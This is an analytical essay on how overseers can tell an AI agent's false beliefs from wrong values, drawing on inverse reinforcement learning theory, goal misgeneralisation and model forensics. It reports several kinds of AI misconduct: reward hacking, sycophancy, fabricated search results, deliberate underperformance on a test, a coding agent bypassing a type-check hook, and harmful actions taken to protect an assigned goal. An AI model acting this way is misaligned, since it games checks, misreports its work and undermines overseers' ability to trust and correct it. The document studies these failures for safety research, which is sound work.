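A poker example in the paper shows the same problem without assuming such incompetence. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and she decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases, even though her goals and beliefs are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the details of Alice's algorithm could show which explanation is right, if one could tell what its internal variables stood for.

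### Whether simplicity can choose between explanations

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are among the simplest that fit.

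They also argue that an account people would accept as reasonable is more complex, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgements about rationality and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule.

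Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the reasonable account is a single symbol. They limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this, so the degenerate pairs remain short in all of them. A language that made the reasonable account equally short would need a built-in theory of motives, and choosing that language would itself be the assumption that simplicity was meant to replace.

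The choice of language matters more for which explanations count as "close" to the simplest. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less probable. A degenerate pair can therefore be within some constant of the minimum length and still be much less probable than the reasonable account. The claim that the two are equally probable depends on the conjecture, which is less convincing for a simple artificial agent than for a human being. If an agent's program multiplies a probability by a loss, the reasonable account may be the shortest.

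Even then, simplicity would not help the overseer of the database, because "1% and 1,000" and "10% and 100" are equally long. The overseer could dismiss every degenerate pair and still not know whether the agent was misinformed or reckless.

### What human agreement shows

People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They want researchers to find a small set of them that would be enough for a machine to infer motives from behaviour.

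Human agreement improves the practical outlook, since a usable set of assumptions evidently exists, but it doesn't weaken the theorem. The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

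Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people infer beliefs and desires from behaviour in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*. In one experiment, participants watched animations of a hungry student walking across a campus to buy lunch. There were three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spaces, one hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student passes the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed about the hidden space. The natural conclusion is that the student most wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although that truck never appears.

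The researchers compared the ratings with a computer model called Bayesian theory of mind. The model calculates how a sensible planner would walk under each of many combinations of beliefs and desires, then assigns higher probability to the combinations that fit the path. Its estimates closely matched the participants' average ratings. A version that assumed the student already knew where the trucks were matched them less well.

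The student's path can separate belief from desire because the student goes to look, much as the paid test separated the database agents. But the model has to assume that the student plans efficiently, learns correctly from what is in view, and could only want one of these three trucks. It also needs a map of what the student can see from each point. And because the student was a cartoon, with no real beliefs or desires to check answers against, the experiment could only measure whether people reason like the model, not whether they are right. These assumptions may suit a person looking for lunch but fit a language model poorly, particularly one that expresses different aims in different runs.

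### Fixing the values or fixing the beliefs

An observer who already knows what an agent values can often work out what it believes. Levine gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores points for curing the patient. A hidden factor determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets how often that factor is present and tells the agent. The point at which the agent switches treatments reveals how effective it thinks each one is. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general version of this result. If an agent chooses well across a wide enough range of such changes, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices. The theorem covers only agents that choose well, and an agent under investigation after a failure may not be one of them.

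Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who reasonably assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that reward and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could work out how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve less well than they could. This conclusion depends on the assumed reward being right, because a player who also wanted to spare a sore shoulder might appear to hold a false belief about where to serve.

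Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming "rational expectations", which means that the agent's probabilities are the true ones. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data and solve for the reward. Rawat and Rust note that even methods that never model the environment explicitly rely on this assumption.

Both approaches can go wrong in the database decision, where the true risk is 10%, the owners' weight is 1,000, and each agent switches at 10.

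| Agent | Inferred belief, if the overseer assumes a weight of 1,000 | Inferred weight, if the overseer assumes a belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 1% (correct) | 100 (wrong) |
| Reckless | 1% (wrong) | 100 (correct) |

An overseer who assumes the agents had the right values will therefore conclude that both were misinformed, while one who assumes they had accurate beliefs will conclude that both were reckless.

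### Two environments and a false belief

Watching the agent in more than one environment can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Changing an action's consequences helps because the action stays attractive only if it is attractive in itself. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for two environments to suffice. Amin and Singh found that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few.

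The proof by Cao and colleagues assumes that the observer knows how actions work in each environment and that the agent plans with the same knowledge. If the agent has false beliefs, the observer solves the equations with the wrong numbers and may get a precise but false answer.

A simplified version of the database decision shows how. Suppose the agent chooses with some randomness, and the logarithm of its odds of running the change rather than waiting is

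(loss from waiting − believed risk × weight on the data) / λ

where λ is a known measure of how random its choices are. The overseer watches it at databases with true risks of 1% and 10%. The difference between the two log-odds, multiplied by λ, is the difference in believed risk times the weight on the data. If the agent knows the risks and has a weight of 1,000, this comes to 9% × 1,000 = 90, and the overseer divides by 9% to recover the 1,000.

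Suppose the agent always puts the risk at a tenth of its true value. Its believed risks are 0.1% and 1%, and the result is 0.9% × 1,000 = 9. The overseer, who assumes the agent knows the true risks, divides by 9% and gets a weight of 100. The misinformed agent therefore looks exactly like the reckless one. This weight fits the agent's choices perfectly, and adding more databases would not reveal the error. If the agent instead believed that the risk was 1% everywhere, its choices would not vary with the true risk, and the overseer would conclude that the agent put no weight on the data.

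Less regular errors may be detectable from behaviour. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no single reward fits both environments. Suppose three databases carry true risks of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the agent estimates them at 1%, 1% and 10%. No single weight can then explain its choices at all three, so the overseer can tell that an assumption is wrong, but not which one. To find out, the overseer can change the agent's beliefs and see whether its choices change accordingly.

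### Small errors in the assumed link

Inferring values from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's values lead to its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual models are versions of the assumption that an agent mostly picks the better option, while people discount the future and respond to risk in more complicated ways. No behavioural model of people will be fully accurate, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about their values. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which departures from the standard models still allow sound conclusions.

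Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that being wrong about which options the agent had is sometimes catastrophic. An overseer might make this mistake after a database loss by assuming that the agent could have waited for a backup when it did not have permission to wait.

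A small error about an agent's motives can reverse the diagnosis. The misinformed agent would accept a loss of up to 9.8 to run the test, and the reckless agent up to 8. Suppose the misinformed agent is also slightly reluctant to run tests, perhaps because its training rewarded short solutions. If this reluctance is equivalent to a loss of 1.8, less than a tenth of the loss from waiting, the agent will accept a loss of only 8, the same as the reckless agent. An overseer who doesn't know about the reluctance will calculate a believed risk of 10% and a weight of 100, both wrong by a factor of ten, and conclude that the agent is reckless.

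Barkan and colleagues found that language models made roughly rational choices. This is some evidence for a simple behavioural model of them, provided that the language models acted on the probabilities they stated.

### Limits on predicting the agent elsewhere

An overseer may care more about predicting what the agent will do next than about explaining its last failure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an agent's future behaviour can be predicted from its past behaviour. It generously assumes that the observer knows what the agent values and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in its original environment.

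In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, A gives a good result for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match every observation from the original setting. In the first, the new patients do well 20% of the time on A and 80% on B. In the second, they do well 80% of the time on A and 40% on B. The AI would choose B under the first model and A under the second, and we can't tell from its record which model it has.

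The record does narrow the range of the AI's possible estimates of B's advantage over A for the new patients, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range had been above zero, the observer could have ruled out A. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such a conclusion is possible. It is easier to reach if the new condition was already common in the original setting, or if the AI has also proved accurate in other environments. If the AI learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

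Uncertainty about values widens the range again. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of the truly good results as good. B's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If we don't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the real one, the range is again −1 to 1.

The same mathematics limits what an overseer can infer about whether an AI knew it was causing harm, a question central to Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming a patient if the patient would have done better under a default decision. If A is the default in the original setting, an AI that chooses B might believe that it harms nobody, or that it harms the 40% of patients who would have done well on A. Both beliefs fit the same success rates. Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer, because any behaviour is compatible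 with a belief that a person's group makes no difference to the result. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair.

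## Wrong objectives: the goal that was written and the goal that was learned

The reckless agent in the database decision weighs the loss of the data at 100, while the owners weigh it at 1,000. If its developers trained it with a reward, they may have written the wrong goal by setting the penalty for lost data at 100, so that even an agent that learned the goal perfectly would be reckless. Or they may have set the penalty at 1,000, and the agent learned a different goal.

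An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward because the wrong goal may earn just as much reward in training as the right one. Suppose every training database carried a risk of either 1% or 30%. An agent with a weight of 1,000 runs the change when the risk is below 2%, and one with a weight of 100 runs it when the risk is below 20%. Both would run the change at 1% and wait at 30%, so they would earn the same reward. They would differ only after training, at a database with a 10% risk, where the first would wait and the second would run the change.

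*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. It proves that if two sufficiently different goals have the same best policies throughout training, and the training method does not favour one capable agent over another, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in other environments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both errors can also occur together, since developers may write a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalise it badly.

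### Comparing the score with the outcome

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests a way to tell a misspecified reward from a misgeneralised goal. An agent trained on a misspecified reward does something unintended that still scores highly on that reward, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly on the training reward because it is pursuing something else.

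An overseer can therefore start by scoring the agent's conduct on the objective as written and comparing that score with the outcome. A high score with a bad outcome points to a fault in the written goal. A low score with skilful pursuit of something else points to a fault in the learned goal, and a low score with clumsy behaviour points to false beliefs or a lack of ability. The overseer should use the expected score or an average over many runs, because a single score depends partly on luck.

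At a database with a true risk of 10%, where waiting has a penalty of 20, the comparison looks like this:

| Agent | Written penalty for losing the data | Expected penalty for running the change | Score compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless, goal written wrongly | 100 | 10 | Better |
| Reckless, goal learned wrongly | 1,000 | 100 | Worse |
| Misinformed | 1,000 | 100 | Worse |

The comparison identifies the agent whose goal was written wrongly, but the other two agents get the same score. Clumsiness is a reason to suspect a false belief, but both of these agents issue the right commands in the right order, and such skill doesn't rule out a false belief.

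*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to check whether an agent is skilfully pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The researchers first tested their agents on game levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute called for the same behaviour. The agents did well, so they had the necessary ability. On levels where the two goals conflicted, the researchers scored the agents on the substitute, which had never been used in training, and found that the agents could still pursue it. This method requires a good guess about the substitute. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the researchers found it hard to define a substitute goal, so they counted the keys an agent was carrying. At most three chests were within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent gave keys too much priority.

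The written goal also has to apply clearly to the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines, because the training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered.

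### The CoastRunners boat

A well-known example of a wrongly written goal is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, trained on these points, that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

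The high score and the unfinished race suggest that the written goal was at fault. A false belief about the game is a poor explanation, because the agent could not have timed its laps so well without learning when the targets came back.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, a reward for steps towards a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means the agent gains points for getting closer to the goal and loses the same number for moving away, so going in circles earns nothing.

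### Tracing a habit to a training reward

Developers of language models rarely write a reward as a formula. They often train a second model to score answers, so the "written" goal is partly learned too. An overseer can still compare the written goal with the learned one by treating whatever scored the model in training as the written goal.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and investigators found it concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per reply in all other replies.

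The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained some of this. The investigators therefore compared the rewards for training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these unwanted words.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples could reinforce it. The badly written reward therefore explains the goblins in Nerdy replies, while those in other replies came from the model learning the habit too broadly. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026,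 removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

Comparing outputs for the same task gives good evidence about the reward, although retraining the model without that reward would be a stronger test. Even tracing the behavior perfectly to the reward would not show what the model had learned. The same reward would encourage the model to rank replies with goblins more highly or to predict, wrongly, that readers enjoy them.

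The same comparison could help explain more harmful habits. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in GPT-5.4 it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. They class it as reward hacking, which implies that the training reward favoured it. Investigators could test this by comparing the rewards for such replies with those for honest ones.

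Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily, is harder to trace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training against a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. But sycophancy can appear before this training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that in the small open model SmolLM3, the share of replies validating the user on one set of questions rose from 19% after mid-training to 81% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

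*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes how the open model OLMo 3 became more sycophantic while learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, even though researchers found very little sycophancy in the data. They suspect that the model learned from the differences between the paired answers rather than from the preferred answers alone. So an overseer who finds nothing wrong in the training data can't rule out training as the cause.

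### CoinRun and the moved coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Since the reward was correct and the agent was skilful, the low score points to a wrongly learned goal.

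An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it, so the score alone doesn't show whether the agent was seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13%. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A third agent, which received no reward on the new levels, formed two guesses about what the original reward was for, and a person picked the correct one, which was getting the coin. After further training on its own estimate of that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It still missed the coin in 28%, so a lack of ability may also explain some of the original agent's failures.

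A false belief could also explain the behaviour, since an agent that wanted the coin and expected it at the end would run there too. Langosco and colleagues also suggest in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". These explanations imply different behaviour in other situations.

| Account of the agent | When it sees a coin partway | At the end wall, with no coin there | At an end wall it can pass through |
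|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and expects it at the end | Takes it | Goes back to look | Stops or goes back |
| Wants the coin but recognises it only at the end | Runs past | Stays or searches nearby | Stops or searches nearby |
| Wants to reach the end wall | Runs past | Stays | Stays |
| Wants to move right | Runs past | Keeps pushing right | Goes through |
| What researchers saw | Usually ran past | Kept jumping against the wall | Went through, 114 times out of 114 |

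Armstrong and colleagues made the observation at the solid wall, where their agent kept jumping with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues ran the test with a wall the agent could pass through. Of the four accounts, only "wants to move right" fits everything they saw.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the actor, the part that chooses the moves. They compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted reward was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They describe this as assigning high value to the wrong objective, but the critic's output could equally count as a false belief, because it predicted reward where there was none.

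That forecast does not explain the actor's moves, however. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor seeking the predicted reward should have stayed there or come back, but it kept running to the right.

More varied training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Such levels would correct either a wrong goal or a false expectation about where the coin is, so the improvement doesn't show which one caused the failure.

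### Whether the agent wanted anything

The tests are strong evidence against the explanation that the agent wants the coin and expects to find it at the wall. They don't rule out that it wants reward and believes moving right will bring it. An agent with that goal and belief would make the same moves as one that wants to move right for its own sake, which is an example of the general problem that behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from values.

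The actor turns an image of the game into a move, and it may have no separate part that represents where it expects the coin to be. If so, the question of whether it had a wrong goal or a false belief may have no answer beyond the description that it moves right and avoids obstacles. An overseer can use that description to predict the failure and choose better training levels.

Langosco and colleagues use a formal definition to test whether an agent was pursuing any goal at all. They compare the probability of its path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, a path that led skilfully to the goal's former location was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing some goal. A path that got stuck had only a 7% probability of being goal-directed. They acknowledge that these calculations quickly become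 impractical in larger environments.

This test can distinguish skilful failure from clumsy failure, but not values from beliefs. The possible explanations include every square in the grid as the agent's goal, but no false beliefs about where the goal is. An agent that mistakenly thought the goal was still in its old square would therefore count as wanting to reach that square.

It is easier to tell a wrong goal from a false belief when an agent has separate parts for choosing and predicting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. False estimates, which it calls delusions, can lead such an agent to favour a bad target. The agent may then appear to have a wrong goal because of a false belief, which developers can examine and correct.

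Thorstad objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems. An agent trained to open chests may hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a good reason not to expect language models to repeat game-playing agents' failures exactly. But a correct explanation is mainly evidence of what a model believes, and the reckless agent's beliefs were correct too. The goblin example also shows that a much more capable model can carry a rewarded habit into situations where the reward never applied, although that habit was harmless.

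### Goodhart's law

A written goal usually relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) attributes this failure to chance, causal mistakes, extreme conditions or another party gaming the measure.

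Even if the designer made no mistake, random error in the proxy can make the chosen option worse than its score suggests, because choosing the highest score also selects for error, as in the optimizer's curse. If true quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an option that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than average. A higher score still means a better expected result in this case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, pushing the score higher can make the true result worse.

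A causal mistake is an error in the designer's world model. Suppose the owners notice that engineers who write long plans rarely lose data, so they reward the agent for long plans. If careful engineers both write long plans and check their backups, the reward will produce longer plans without any more checking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant add that acting on a relationship can change it even when the designer understood it correctly. Enough windmills in one area will alter the wind they were built to use.

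A proxy can also work in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this to extrapolation and notes that these failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply. In the database decision, the owners might reward speed because their fastest engineers are also their best. But an agent under enough pressure to be fast could save the most time by never making a backup.

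CoastRunners involves both causal and extreme-condition failures. When people drove the course, they both collected points and finished the race. The agent found a way to score without driving the course, using a strategy unlike normal play. OpenAI's researchers wanted a boat that finished the race and assumed that the score would reflect this. Their error came from a false belief about what the layout of the targets made possible, not from their values.

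An evaluator's false beliefs can enter an agent's objective in the same way. Friedl and colleagues consider training that rewards answers that an evaluator judges correct. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes this reward will give the answers the evaluator would accept, even when it believes they are false. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent.

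The reckless agent could have a similar history. Suppose its developers agree that the data is worth 1,000 but believe a nightly snapshot would reduce the loss to 100, so they set the training penalty at 100. If the snapshot is on the same volume as the data, as the backups were in the PocketOS case, a failed change destroys both and the loss is still 1,000. The agent's weight is wrong because its developers had a false belief. Once they learn where the snapshot is, they will want to correct the penalty, but the agent will stay reckless until they retrain it. Developers who cared too little about the data could have produced the same agent, and learning about the snapshot would give them no reason to change the penalty.

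## Changing what the agent believes and watching what it does

Suppose the overseer has established that one in ten changes to databases like this one destroys the data. The misinformed agent and the reckless agent both ran the change, and the overseer can't distinguish them by only raising or lowering the stakes. The overseer can instead use an intervention, which means deliberately changing an agent's information or surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes. Here, the overseer restores the situation as it was just before the decision and tells the agent that the risk is 10%.

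As described earlier, the misinformed agent will then wait, while the reckless agent, which already believed the figure, will run the change again.

An overseer with many databases can learn more by telling the agent the risk to each one. An agent starts to wait when the stated risk times its weight on the data exceeds 20, the loss from waiting. The misinformed agent starts to wait at 2% and the reckless agent at 20%. Dividing 20 by these percentages gives their weights, 1,000 and 100. The overseer has also varied the loss from waiting and found that each agent expects to lose 10 when it relies on its own estimate of the risk. Dividing 10 by each weight gives those estimates, 1% and 10%.

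This even separates the misinformed agent from the state-dependent agent, which cares less about delay when the database is fragile but otherwise makes the same choices. The state-dependent agent already believes the risk is 10%, so the message doesn't change its decision. It would wait only if the message stated a risk of about 18% or more.

A single message can still mislead the overseer about an agent with two faults.

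| Agent | Own estimate | Weight on the data | Expected loss when told 10% | Decision when told 10% | Stated risk at which it starts to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | Waits | 2% |
| Reckless | 10% | 100 | 10 | Runs the change | 20% |
| Moderately wrong on both | 5% | 300 | 30 | Waits | 6.7% |
| Badly wrong on both | 1% | 100 | 10 | Runs the change | 20% |

After one message, the third agent seems only misinformed and the fourth only reckless. The last column shows the third agent's low weight, but the fourth agent's false belief appears only in its own estimate.

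### Whether the message works as intended

The test assumes that the agent believes the message and that the message changes nothing else. Either assumption can fail.

Suppose the misinformed agent bases its 1% estimate on 1,000 earlier changes, of which 10 failed, and the overseer shows it a report of 100 other changes, of which 10 failed. If the agent pools the two, its new estimate is 20 out of 1,100, or 1.8%. It computes an expected loss of 18 and runs the change, just as the reckless agent would. To avoid confusing the two agents, the overseer can ask for the agent's estimate after it sees the report and before it decides, although the question may itself make the agent more careful.

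Sometimes the agent never sees the information. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how features of the environment affect models' behaviour, includes a task in which a model reviews transcripts for reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) and then decides whether to halt a deployment. Many models often failed to read all the transcripts, which explained their high rate of "unsanctioned behaviour" on the task.

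The message can also change more than the agent's estimate of the risk. Suppose an agent takes any mention of risk as a hint that it should wait, and counts ignoring a hint as a loss of 25. The reckless agent then computes 10 + 25 = 35 and waits, so it looks misinformed. The overseer could detect this with a control message that has the same text but gives a figure of 1%. The agent would compute 1 + 25 = 26 and still wait, although even an agent with the owners' weights would go ahead at that risk.

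An imperfect message can still provide useful evidence. After one loss, a false belief was twice as probable as wrong values. Now suppose that 90% of misinformed agents would wait when told the risk, while 20% of reckless agents would wait because they took the message as a hint. Reckless agents are then eight times as likely as misinformed ones to run the change anyway (80% versus 10%), so if the agent runs it, wrong values become four times as probable as a false belief. A hundred more reruns with the same message would add much less than a hundred times this evidence, because an agent that distrusts the message once will probably distrust it again.

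The overseer can also tell the agent that the owners count the loss of the data as 1,000. If the agent's weight of 100 was its guess at their wishes, it will now compute 100 and wait, but if it knew their figure and ignored it, it will carry on. The agent's response helps show whether it knowingly went against the owners, which the first message leaves open.

### Runs that never reach a decision

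Bad actions can fall after an intervention because the agent gets stuck more often, not because it chooses better. Suppose that, in 100 reruns without the message, the agent runs the change 40 times, waits 10 times and gets stuck 50 times. In 100 reruns with the message, it runs the change 20 times, waits 5 times and gets stuck 75 times. The rate of bad actions has halved, but in both sets the agent runs the change in 80% of the reruns where it doesn't get stuck.

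Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate the two effects with a simple identity:

rate of harmful action = probability of reaching a decision × probability that the decision is harmful

Researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it had to either do something harmful or lose an assigned goal. In simulated workplaces, harmful actions were rare mostly because the model never reached a decision, and they became rarer the more it had to find out for itself. An overseer who looked only at the overall rate of harmful actions would have mistaken these cases for refusals.

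When the researchers put the choice to the model directly, it was more likely to choose the harmful option if the goal was more important, and less likely if the harm was more severe. The sum of these two effects explained more than half of the variation in its answers to conflicts that the researchers had not used to estimate them. At least for this model, it makes sense to describe the choices as weighing one loss against another.

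### Model forensics

Real agents seldom have a single number that an overseer can correct. In *Model Incrimination*, Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) describe a two-step method, which they now call model forensics, for investigating such agents. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, and lists possible explanations for its behavior. The investigator then tests these explanations, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again.

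The chain of thought may misstate the agent's real reasons, so at this stage the investigator uses it only as a source of ideas. It is still hard to replace for that purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a perfect detector that answered yes-or-no questions about a model would not be enough, because the investigator would still need to know what to ask.

Some changes remove a suspected cause to see how much of the behaviour disappears. Others test a prediction about what a model with a given motive would do in a new situation. The team relies more on predictions to confirm an explanation, because a specific prediction that comes true is hard to explain any other way. Since nobody can look up the real motive afterwards, the team looks for agreement between experiments that could not all be wrong for the same reason.

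Several of the cases collected by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues involved a false belief about the situation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared deceptive when it fabricated web search results in place of real ones that contained planted, defamatory claims about Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the text for a prompt injection, an attempt to control an agent through the material it reads, and had learned in training to ignore such attempts. In another, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a mathematics test after reading in documentation that a high score would affect its deployment. It had often taken this as an instruction to underperform.

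The case of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, is less clear. It had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, but it often just copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the investigators made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped, and they concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement rather than reward hacking. However, a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop, because having to write these reports suggests that someone will read them.

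### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The team's most detailed case is a small programming job given to the same model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library to stop anyone from saving new work to the project's history while the code contained type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of data). It then had to add a marker file and save that to the history. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the model's own work. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

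The agent's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", along with the argument that its approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators therefore suspected laziness, a disposition towards less effort. They first asked whether the agent had taken the shortcut deliberately or by mistake.

To test whether the model was avoiding work, the investigators reduced the number of type errors. The rate at which it took the shortcut fell smoothly, as expected if it was avoiding work. They also tested whether it wrongly believed that it ought to leave the errors alone. A model with that belief should sometimes give the same advice about somebody else's project, but this one never did when they put the question in the third person.

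These results favour laziness, but a different false belief could also produce both. The model might have expected that attempting hundreds of fixes would use up its time or break the library. It would then take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, and it could still advise others to fix them. Researchers could test this by telling the model that it has plenty of time and a safe copy to work on.

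Third-person advice may also be a poor guide to what a model believes while it is working. In another of the team's environments, Kimi K2 Thinking opened a file containing a secret number. When the investigators continued its run and asked whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they asked in the third person, it never said yes. The model may have been excusing itself when asked about its own run, or its view of the situation may have changed as it worked. If its view had changed, its third-person advice would not reveal the belief it had acted on.

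The investigators then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would find the shortcut. If the model knew, they expected it to pick a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing everything, but it never showed this pattern.

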